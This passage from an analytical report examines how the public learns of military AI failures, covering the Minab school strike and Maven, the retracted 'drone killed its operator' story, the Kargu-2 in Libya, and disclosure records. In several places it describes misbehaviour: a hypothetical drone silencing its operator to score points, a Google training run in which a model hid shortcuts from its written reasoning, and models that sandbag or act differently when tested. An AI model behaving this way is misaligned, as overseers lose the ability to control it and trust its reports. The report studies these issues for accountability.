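The system also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, but published descriptions of Claude's work differ. The Decoder wrote that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both could be loose descriptions of the same process, in which Claude finds a place in a document and Maven or an officer turns it into a proposed target. But the two accounts give readers very different impressions of Claude's role in choosing targets.

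None of these general descriptions shows what Maven did with the building in Minab. But officials told The New York Times in March that investigators had examined whether AI models, data-processing programs or other technical means of gathering intelligence were to blame.

### Human error, AI or both

Albergotti (2026) made the most detailed case against blaming AI in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that the compound was probably on a list that analysts had built over decades. AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving targets, while the compound was a fixed site. Human reviewers should have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. A former senior defence official also warned The Washington Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved,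 because he would have been surprised if the site had not already been on a list.

Albergotti's sources thought AI might even have prevented the strike. Reviewers who notice something odd can ask for computer vision software to compare new satellite images with old ones. This might have revealed the new walls and entrance, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for it.

This is good evidence that people made serious mistakes, but it does not rule out a contribution from AI. Albergotti wrote that AI would be unlikely to make this kind of error, but that depends on what information the model receives. A program that can read the school's website might well discover the school, while one that reads only the database would probably repeat the old label. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, said that feeding current and accurate data into a model is the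 biggest challenge. Albergotti also concluded in March, while the official inquiry was still going on, that the early suspicion of AI had "turned out to be wrong".

Critics say the military relied too heavily on AI, according to the Arms Control Association. The best argument for this view is that a single person might check each target and approve each strike with too little time to do either well. Three people who know the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets might not have been rechecked because the operation was so fast and so large. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* likewise argues that human analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations.

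The speed of the first day's strikes is weaker evidence of rushed review than it seems. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers did not have to check them at that rate. The United States and Israel had spent thousands of hours preparing their target lists, and the Minab compound was a fixed site that could be checked in advance. However, the military added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, which could have taken reviewers away from the older ones.

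Human error and AI can both contribute to the same disaster. Suppose that an analyst forgets to change a building's label from "naval facility" to "school". Maven copies the old label, ranks the building highly and displays it on a clean, current-looking map. A reviewer with 200 other targets to check trusts the display and approves the building as a target. The analyst and the reviewer both made mistakes, and the software worked as designed. But the software also helped to cause the strike if the building would have stayed off the first day's list without Maven's ranking, or if a slower process would have given the reviewer time to look at a new image.

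Officials told The New York Times that the strike was ultimately "human error", whatever the inquiry found about AI. They were saying who was responsible, which is a separate question from whether AI contributed. Admiral Cooper did much the same when he said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A commander can make the final decision and still base it on information from software.

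In the imagined example, Maven passes on a wrong label in the way its operators would expect, so it does not misbehave. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war had largely done what their programmers intended, and that the people using them might not have been able to keep up. Their judgement is about the whole campaign and does not establish how Maven handled this one building.

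The debate has also drawn on Pentagon figures from 2024, cited by Air Force Times. According to these figures, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures have little bearing on Minab. They are old, and they measure how well software recognises objects in images, whereas the problem in Minab was knowing what a familiar building was now used for. The sky over the city was also clear that morning, according to a reconstruction by AP (2026).

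### The records that would settle it

The dispute is about a few steps in the handling of one building, so a small number of records could resolve most of it.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The site's entry in the targeting database, with every change | What the building's label was on 28 February, who had to keep it current, and when anyone last checked it |
| Maven's log for the site | Whether Maven suggested the building or a person entered it; its rank and coordinates; and which image, date and warnings appeared on the screen |
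| The inputs and outputs of Claude, or any other language model, about the site | Whether a model summarised documents about the building, and whether those documents mentioned a school |
| The vetting and approval file | Who checked the target, when, for how long and with which images; who gave legal advice; and who approved the strike |

AI played a small part if the entry was decades old, a planner selected it by hand, and Maven only helped to assign a missile. If Maven suggested the building or moved it up the list, and the reviewer saw no sign that the information was old, AI contributed to the strike along with the people who had left the entry unchanged. If Maven displayed a clear warning and a commander dismissed it, the software performed better than the people.

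The database entry would not be enough on its own, because it cannot show what a reviewer saw on the screen. The approval file could show when an officer signed, but not why the building had come to him for approval. Investigators would need to put the records in order and compare their times.

The public does not know how complete these records are. The reported warnings suggest that at least some record of what planners saw has survived. But military software does not always keep such records, and the Army's command network had no log of its users' actions when Chiulli reviewed it. If Maven recorded the final list but not the earlier rankings, the investigators may have been unable to work out how the building got onto the list.

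The Pentagon could publish a short summary instead of the records. It could state whether Maven suggested the site, how old the image was and whether anyone saw a warning, without revealing other targets or how the United States gathers intelligence. Britain published a six-page account of this kind on the Tornado shootdown.

### What Anthropic and Palantir said

Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to The Washington Post in March. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon because it wanted to forbid the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The administration had called the company a "supply chain risk" and was replacing Claude on its networks. When Anthropic sued on 9 March, its lawyers argued that the Pentagon had used the company's tools in the attack on Iran, but they cited press reports as evidence.

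In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). It is plausible that he did not know, because the military was using Claude to process classified information. Microsoft similarly could not see what ran on the Israeli military's own servers. The public therefore could not learn from Amodei whether Claude was involved.

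Palantir went further and said there was no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The reports about an old database partly support this claim, but Palantir has a commercial interest in the answer, and outsiders cannot check its statement without Maven's log. "At fault" is also a narrow phrase, because software that accurately displayed a wrong label might not be at fault but could still have helped send a missile to the school.

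If the Pentagon has replaced Claude since the strike, Claude's saved inputs and outputs matter even more, because investigators may no longer be able to rerun the same model on the same system with the same documents.

*Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration said it had used Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company, for strikes on Iran. The administration said this in a federal lawsuit in which it was defending one of Musk's data centres. No public evidence links Grok to Minab. The government had a reason to advertise Grok's military value in that case, but it has had no such reason to explain what Maven displayed about the school.

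## Two mistaken stories about autonomous weapons

Some people blamed AI for the Minab strike before anyone outside the military had seen Maven's log. When records are missing, the public can also hear about AI misbehaviour that never happened or that nobody has confirmed. Two such stories about autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, spread around the world. The first, in 2021, was that a Turkish drone had hunted down soldiers in Libya without human control. The second, in 2023, was that an American drone had killed its own operator in a simulation.

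### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, held a conference on air combat in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. One speaker, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, was the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations and also commanded a test unit at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. He warned the audience not to rely too much on AI, saying it was easy to trick and found unexpected ways to achieve its goals.

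As an example, Hamilton described a drone that had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each attack. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes refused permission. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," he said. In his account, the trainers then took away points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it.

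Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, the society's long summary of the event, called this a "simulated test" and quoted Hamilton as saying, "We were training it in simulation". The passage came near the end, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Snippets soon circulated on Twitter, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023). Defence Connect, an Australian trade site, reported the test as real in *Skynet goes rogue*.

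Reporters asked Hamilton's test wing for an interview on 1 June, but the wing said he was unavailable (Air Force Times, 2023). The next day, Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied that the service had run any such simulation. The society added a correction in which Hamilton admitted that he "misspoke" and said the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to," he said, because the outcome was plausible anyway.

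Stefanek suggested that others had taken Hamilton's comments out of context. In another statement, quoted in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023), the Air Force blamed "inaccurate reporting". This was unfair to the reporters. Some headlines were lurid, but the society had quoted Hamilton, the official in charge of AI tests, describing a simulation in the first person. Hamilton's explanation that he misspoke fits the quotations better.

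The denial is probably true. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was* questioned how much the headquarters press office would know about an obscure test at Eglin, which could have taken place entirely on a computer. That was a reasonable doubt about Stefanek's statement, but Hamilton, who was much better placed to know, also denied it. Still, outsiders had only his word and the Air Force's, and both had an interest in ending the affair. The Air Force did not arrange an interview with him when DefenseScoop asked for one.

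### Why a drone might gain by attacking its operator

Hamilton's story illustrates a real problem in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries many actions, often in simulation, and learns to repeat those that earn the most points. Designers use the points to represent what they want, but they can easily leave something out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone finds ten missile sites and gets 10 points for each one it destroys. The operator approves attacks on six and forbids the other four. If the drone silences the operator, nobody can forbid an attack, and the drone attacks all ten.

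| What the drone does | Points at first | Points after a 50-point penalty for killing the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 100 |

The penalty makes killing the operator a bad choice, but the drone still gains as much as before by destroying the tower. If the designers also penalised that, the drone might gain by flying out of radio range. Giving points only for sites the operator has approved would be better, because a drone that silenced the operator would then earn nothing. Even then, the drone might gain by making harmless objects look like missile sites to the operator.

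A program can learn such behaviour without any hostility towards people. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that these programs often do surprising things, but rarely because they understand their situation and turn on their controllers. More often, he said, they take their instructions literally or find a loophole in the scoring. He gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it would never lose.

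Hamilton's scenario also requires the simulation's designers to have let the drone treat silence as permission and fire at its operator without approval. The War Zone asked how a drone that needed human approval could have got around that requirement, and why its programmers had not blocked attacks on friendly forces.

Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, did not think the incident could have happened as Hamilton described, and said the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons would have caught anything like it. He may be right that competent designers would avoid such an obvious mistake. But his confidence in the review is hard to share, because as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through it.

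### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The second story began with a 548-page report completed in March 2021 by the UN Panel of Experts that investigates breaches of the sanctions on Libya. It described an offensive a year earlier by forces of the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli against Khalifa Haftar's troops. A Red Cross case study by Rešlová, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints the passage.

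The panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by either uncrewed combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems". It named the Kargu-2 as an example of these autonomous weapons, along with other loitering munitions. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives onto it, as loitering munitions do. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

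Zachary Kallenborn and David Hambling were the first to report on this passage, according to *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a comment from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. IntelliNews' *Turkey 'possibly behind world's first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone'* quotes Kallenborn as writing, cautiously, that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack," it would probably be the first known case involving AI.

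The headlines were more dramatic, though many kept the word "may", as in Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) and The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed to*. *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said without qualification that the UN report "has revealed that autonomous weapons systems have been used".

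The passage does not establish that a Kargu-2 chose a target itself. The panel described how the weapons had been programmed, not what a particular drone did in an attack. It also listed several kinds of weapon in one sentence, so readers cannot tell which weapon hit which target. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, told The Verge, in an article that Rešlová also reprints, that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but "we don't necessarily know if it was". Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that machine learning played a part.

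The passage also does not establish that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, as Al-Monitor (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) both noted. The Verge wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drone attacks. In the panel's text, however, these words follow a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and precede "even when used in a passive electro-optical role", which makes sense for a missile system but not for soldiers. The phrase that looks most like evidence of deaths therefore probably refers to destroyed equipment, though its crews may have died too. McDonald also pointed out that the fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which would make it hard to attribute any death to a drone.

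Even if the killing were proven, whether it was a "first" would depend on the definition of an autonomous weapon. The Harpy, a loitering munition that Israel developed in the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and dive onto any air-defence radar it detects. If it counts as an autonomous weapon, such weapons have existed for decades. Kallenborn still thought the Kargu-2 was different because it seems to use AI to recognise targets. He explained that a child walking down a street does not carry a powerful radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

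STM had advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" for use against vehicles and people. After the headlines, its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacked autonomously and pointed to the role of "a manual operator pressing a button", according to the EurAsian Times. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that Turkish forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order.

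The advertisement and the denials can both be true, because a drone can have an autonomous mode that nobody used in Libya. But STM had a commercial reason to promote this ability and a political reason to deny having used it on people. The panel's evidence was no easier to check. TurDef reported that it came from confidential sources, and the United Nations declined to comment, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021). A log from the drone could have shown when an operator pressed the button and what was in the camera's view at the time. Witnesses could not have helped much because, as Kallenborn said, a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

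### Claims without records

Both stories came from sources that reporters would normally trust, namely the officer in charge of AI tests and a UN panel. Neither came with a log, test report or other official record that outsiders could examine. Hamilton's test had no records because it never happened, but reporters could not tell whether the Air Force was keeping a real test secret.

A similar claim from Ukraine spread in 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that in a test around mid-2024, ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar had cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. On 10 June, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) presented the claim as fact in its headline. Ukraine has not confirmed the test, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*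 (2026) pointed out. Yet on 11 June, an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) called the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing human deaths in combat.

The claim may be true, but a drone developer could gain commercially from it, and the drones' design leaves little evidence to check it against. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Kokhanovskyy said, "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video." If the drones stored nothing that survived the attack, even the people who launched them may not know exactly what they hit.

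The evidence was much better for an attack in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Russian drone heading for a petrol station crashed into a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. The New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators found small Nvidia computers and cameras, but no antennas, in the wreckage of this drone and others. A missing antenna does not prove that a drone chooses its own targets, because it could also be flying to programmed coordinates. But Ukrainian officials said the computer was not encrypted, so they could read code showing which objects the drone was trained to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks.

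This evidence also has gaps. The investigators belong to one side in the war, and the reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones that had not exploded. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) noted in its summary that the article does not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Still, Nvidia identified its module from the reporters' photographs, and other experts could examine the code if Ukraine let them. Nobody has offered comparable evidence about the Kargu-2 attacks or the Chasiv Yar test.

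### What false reports cost

A false story can keep misleading people long after it is corrected. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that it is "far, far harder to retract a story" than to publish one. He thought Hamilton's account had confirmed the worst fears of people who already distrusted the military's use of AI, and that the correction had not changed their minds. This is an experienced officer's impression from the following two weeks, not a measurement of public opinion.

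Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, argued in Small Wars Journal that disputed claims can shape military doctrine, purchases and diplomacy before anyone establishes the facts. A government that wrongly believed its rivals were already using fully autonomous weapons might hurry to build its own.

Corrections could also make later true reports easier to dismiss. If an engineer leaked evidence that a real drone had learned to ignore its operator, officials could cast doubt on it by recalling that Colonel Hamilton misspoke. None of the accounts of these two stories provides evidence for this hypothesis. Shanahan's impression was that some people thought, after the correction, that "it could have happened", and they might instead believe the next report more readily. Researchers could test for both effects by showing some people Hamilton's story and its correction, then giving everyone a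 well-documented account of a real failure and comparing how many in each group believe it.

The reaction may also discourage officials from talking about faults. Hamilton had used the example to argue for taking the ethics of AI seriously, and Scharre said that the Pentagon's instinct in such controversies is to "put up this defensive shield". If the simulation had been real, it would have been a good use of testing, because engineers would have found a dangerous flaw without anyone getting hurt. But an officer who remembers the June 2023 headlines might hesitate to describe such a test in public.

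## What the cases show about learning of AI misbehaviour

Mistaken reports about military AI reach the public through the same channels as accurate ones. The last two rows of this table cover an unconfirmed claim and a test that never took place.

| Case | Lag | Who started the disclosure | Did the cause become public? | Did the government confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot does not engage a Scud at Dhahran, 1991 | 100 days for the software fault, a year for the full account | The Army, then a news agency and GAO | Yes | Yes |
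| Patriot's overstated success rate, 1991 | Up to a year | A physicist, Theodore Postol | Partly | Partly; the Army lowered its claims |
| Patriots shoot down two allied aircraft, 2003 | Days for the losses, 14 months or more for the causes | Nobody could hide the losses; official inquiries gave the causes | Mostly for the British jet, less for the American one | Yes |
| TRW's warhead recognition, 1997 | More than two and a half years | An engineer, Nira Schwartz | No | The sensor's faults, but not a software failure |
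| Army headset, 2021 | A year | The inspector general | No; blacked out | Yes, but the Army disputed the conclusion |
| Lapse of the responsible AI council, 2024 | Nearly two years | A Senate committee and GAO | Yes | Yes |
| Army drone swarm too immature to demonstrate, 2024 | Up to 20 months | The Pentagon test office | No | Yes |
| Navy drone boats, 2025 | A week to six months | Insiders, with documents and video | Partly | The capsizing, but not the software's part |
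| Army command network, 2025 | 26 days | Someone who leaked a memo | Yes | In substance |
| Altius drone crashes, 2025 | Within a month | Someone who leaked a test summary | No | The summary came from the Air Force |
| Lavender, 2023 | About five and a half months | Six intelligence officers | Partly | No |
| School in Minab, 2026 | Five days for who was responsible | Reporters, with images and anonymous officials | Partly | No |
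| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | About a year | A UN panel | No | No; Turkey denied it |
| Colonel Hamilton's drone, 2023 | None | Hamilton | Nothing happened | The Air Force denied it |

### What came first, and what came last

The public usually got its first reliable news from visible damage or a leaked document. The main exceptions are TRW and Lavender, where insiders described what they had seen. Officials conceded little in either case, probably because a person's account is easier to dispute than a video or their own memo. The public learned about the drone swarm without a crash or a leak, because the law required the test office to report.

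However, a government does not have to confirm anything, even when there is damage. An American official told AP that the military had evidence "almost immediately" of a strike on the site of the Minab school, but the Pentagon has still not published any findings.

Official reports tended to come later and explain more. The best examples are GAO's account of the Patriot's clock and Britain's summary of the Tornado inquiry. But an inquiry can only explain what somebody recorded. The Defense Science Board wrote of the 2003 incidents that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". GAO spent a year and a half on TRW's software without establishing whether it worked. The Army's network was an exception, because the leaked memo was itself an official assessment and was more specific about the flaws than the Army's later statements.

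The public usually learned about causes inside the software last. Less than two weeks after the Minab strike, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In September, almost seven months after the strike, Bloomberg reported that investigators blamed staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI as well as old intelligence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarised that story, but its headline was overstated because the Pentagon had published nothing and AI was only one of several factors. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

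If Bloomberg's sources are right, AI helped put the school on the list. But this is still an anonymous account of an unpublished inquiry, and it conflicts with what other officials said in March.

AI's role in an earlier strike took much longer to become public. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, American helicopters hit a vehicle carrying three farm workers and killed two of them. The survivor told his story to NPR that year. Shabibi (2026) points out in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty monitor Airwars, that Maven's part became known only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Maven's software had spotted the vehicle after human observers missed it, and the ground commander then called in the attack. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. The software may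 have worked as intended, since there was a vehicle and the dispute is about who was in it.

Dhahran is the exception because the Army named the software in its first public account. The Patriot followed rules that people had written, so an engineer could find the faulty arithmetic and repeat it by hand. Even so, The Seattle Times reported that the Army's investigators concluded nobody would ever know for certain the exact reason for the failure. A program that has learned from examples may have no single faulty line for an engineer to find.

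### Four steps to becoming public

An incident becomes public only if someone notices it, a record of it survives, someone who knows passes it on, and someone publishes it. Suppose the chances of these steps are 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. The chance that the incident becomes public is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.096, or about 10 percent.

If the chance that someone notices falls to 0.1 and the other chances stay the same, the result is 0.012, or about 1 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has the data to estimate the real ones.

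The steps also affect one another. The multiplication still works if each number is the chance of a step once the earlier steps have happened, but then changing only one number is unrealistic. An error that only a specialist would notice is also harder to explain to a reporter, so the true result might be below 1 percent. On the other hand, an auditor who notices an error will normally record and report it, which makes the next two steps much more likely. The order can also vary, since a log often exists before anyone notices a problem and may be the only reason they notice it.

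The known cases differ in where information was missing or delayed. The 1991 Patriot had no built-in data recorder, as GAO found, and the prototype of the Army's network kept no log of what users did. In the TRW case, Schwartz noticed the problem and wrote it down, but the public didn't learn of it for years. In the Minab case, information reached investigators quickly and reporters soon after, but publication of the official findings stalled.

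For AI, the first step is probably the weakest. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk depends on "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not on whether a person or a machine decides. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm in their AI tools, so the tools lack them. The Israeli army reportedly stopped assessing the damage after strikes on junior militants. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing its casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025. The command may still make such estimates internally, but outsiders can no longer compare them with reports from people on the ground.

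### Which misbehaviour would anyone notice?

Dramatic errors are the easiest to notice, even when they are extremely rare. In 2003, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a war where some 60 Patriot batteries were deployed. The Defense Science Board concluded that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very unlikely errors could lead to shootings.

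People could see that something was wrong with the Patriot missile system without understanding its software. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon test office, asked, "Why were the Patriots even shooting at aircraft?" But people who notice the damage may not notice the misbehaviour that caused it.

A small, steady bias is much harder to see. Suppose a target-ranking program gives slightly too high a score to houses with many visitors. Each strike has a plausible explanation, and the error appears only when someone compares hundreds of strikes.

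Somalia shows how difficult this comparison is for outsiders. The US military introduced Maven there in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, used Airwars' records to compare the two years before with the two years after:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
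| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

These figures cast doubt on the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, but they cannot show that it made them more dangerous. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the rules for strikes there. The number of strikes is also small enough that chance alone could explain the rise in the share that harmed civilians, which was about 6 percentage points with a 95 percent margin of error of about 11 points. A researcher would need about 700 strikes in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size.

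Outsiders also do not know which strikes used Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this. Shabibi therefore calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The military could make a much better comparison if it kept a log of the strikes Maven contributed to, but it would still have to separate Maven's effect from that of the change in rules.

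Users notice a steady error if it is large enough. Special operators found an early version of Maven useless and disconnected it, according to Lawfare, which draws on Manson's book. They later found that it could sometimes help, although more than half its detections were still wrong. Maven's users knew about errors this large years before the book described them. Users would probably not disconnect a model that is wrong 3 percent more often than it should be.

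A system can also misbehave by gaming its measure of success, which AI researchers call reward hacking. If a ranking program learned to put forward whichever buildings analysts approve fastest, its approval rate would rise, and a manager who watched only that rate would think the program was improving. Someone would need a second measure to notice the problem, such as a later check of what the buildings were. The Patriot's count of "probable kills" in 1991 had a similar weakness, which only ground damage and television footage exposed.

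Google gave a good example from civilian AI in October 2026. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read it for signs of cheating. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning a good grade without properly doing the task.

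Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. During the run, solutions showed 26 percent more of the characteristics associated with shortcuts, but the model used 61 percent fewer words about shortcuts in its reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that it failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the increase in omissions.

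If the 26 percent figure reflects the true increase, a model that took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently, would take 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but someone who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

This small run is good evidence that misbehaviour can become harder to see during training, even when the developers are trying to discourage it. However, the run did not feed into any model Google released and had nothing to do with weapons. Google could count the silent shortcuts because it had both the reasoning and the finished solutions. A military log that stored only a model's final list of targets would not allow the same check.

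Cheating may be getting less common. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If this also holds for models in military use, there will be fewer incidents to discover. But armed forces also use older models and specialised ones, such as image-recognition programs, and we can infer little about those from these results.

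A system that behaves differently when someone tests it would be harder still to catch. A model might recognise a test from its artificial details and act more carefully than it would in use, or deliberately do badly to appear less capable. Either way, the testers' report would be wrong even though they wrote it honestly. Nothing in the known military cases points to this behaviour, but they would look the same if it had happened unnoticed.

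The obvious check is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, and researchers at Google DeepMind have the data to do this. In one test, they gave a model a programming problem and a timing script it was not allowed to edit, and an automated grader counted how often it cheated. They also ran automated graders on the model's answers to 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from real users, though they warned that many of the answers flagged were probably false alarms. The Pentagon's testers would need similar records from the field. The test office could not get the Army's data on how even the Patriot, a much simpler system, performed in a major war.

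### What the public can read about civilian models

The public can learn far more about misbehaviour in civilian models than in classified systems. In May 2025 Anthropic published a long description of Claude Opus 4 and its tests. It covered reward hacking and, for the first time, included a detailed assessment of ways the model might act against its developers' intentions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on tests by outside organisations and on gaming of instructions, cheating, awareness of being tested and deliberate underperformance.

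These documents are limited because the companies write them about their own products and decide what to include. It is also easier to be frank about a small experimental run than about a model with a billion users. But the documents contain definitions and numbers, so outsiders can notice when a result gets worse or disappears from the next report.

The public has little comparable material on classified use. The Pentagon inspector general's two most relevant evaluations of Maven are classified, and so is the number of strikes Maven has assisted. Claude is a partial exception because people can read Anthropic's tests of the public models. But those tests cannot show how Claude behaves inside Maven, where it reads different documents and works with other software.

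Governments disclose less about harm from these systems than companies do about AI cheating in tests. In an article about a man who died in an American strike on a parked car, Airwars wrote that the US military's admission would be the first time any military had acknowledged civilian harm from an AI-assisted strike. Israel has never acknowledged such harm from its AI-assisted strikes in Gaza.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If an enemy knew that a recognition model confused tanks with lorries under certain nets, it could use those nets to hide its tanks. The case for secrecy is much weaker for a general figure, such as how often a model gamed its instructions in testing, because an enemy could not use that figure to hide tanks.

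### The cases nobody knows about

The table leaves out every failure that stayed hidden, and it has almost no examples of a small bias in a targeting model. Such biases may be rare, or the existing channels may hardly ever reveal them, and the table does not show which.

The number of hidden failures can't be reliably estimated with the method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not seen, which compares two separate lists. Suppose that auditors reveal 20 failures in a decade and reporters reveal 15, with 6 on both lists. If the two work independently, the reporters' 15 are like a random sample of all failures. Auditors found 6 of those 15, or 40 percent, so their 20 failures would be 40 percent of a total of 50. The two lists together contain 29, so 21 would be hidden. But auditors and reporters often follow up each other's work, so their lists are not independent. More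 importantly, the method assumes that every failure has a similar chance of discovery. A bias that left no trace would have almost no chance of appearing on either list, so the estimate would leave it out.

China and Russia are also missing from the table, although both have large armed forces with an interest in AI. The table mainly reflects how much the United States publishes, so it might give the misleading impression that American systems fail most often. Outsiders have learned about Russian AI drones partly from wreckage held by Ukraine. Wreckage can reveal what a drone was built to recognise, but not what its makers' test reports contained or which complaints its operators reported.

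Fenster's argument that little of any size stays secret offers some reassurance, because many people know of a large failure and only one of them has to talk. Suppose each person who knows has a 5 percent chance of telling a reporter, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one talks is about 10 percent if two people know and about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰) if 20 do. The argument fits the record well. According to a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), the Minab strike was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991, if the reported death toll is right. American responsibility came out within days. The Pentagon probably could not have hidden a similar event in a country with phones and satellite coverage.

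The argument is weaker when people know only parts of the story. If a biased model contributed to 200 deaths in 150 separate strikes, thousands of relatives, neighbours, pilots and analysts would know about one strike or another. None of them would know about the bias, and most would see each death as an ordinary mistake of war. The harm could be as large as in Minab without anyone knowing enough to leak it.

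Whether the public learns of a failure also depends on what happens to people who talk and whether others dare to publish what they say. Several of the American insiders lost their jobs or risked losing them, but reporters could print what they said and members of Congress could ask about it. Russian engineers might know just as much about a faulty drone but have nobody at home who dares to publish it.

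## Proposals for better disclosure

American lawmakers can decide what the Pentagon must record, report and publish, though they cannot make frightened Russian engineers talk. In 2026, members of Congress proposed several such requirements for military AI.

### What the law requires now

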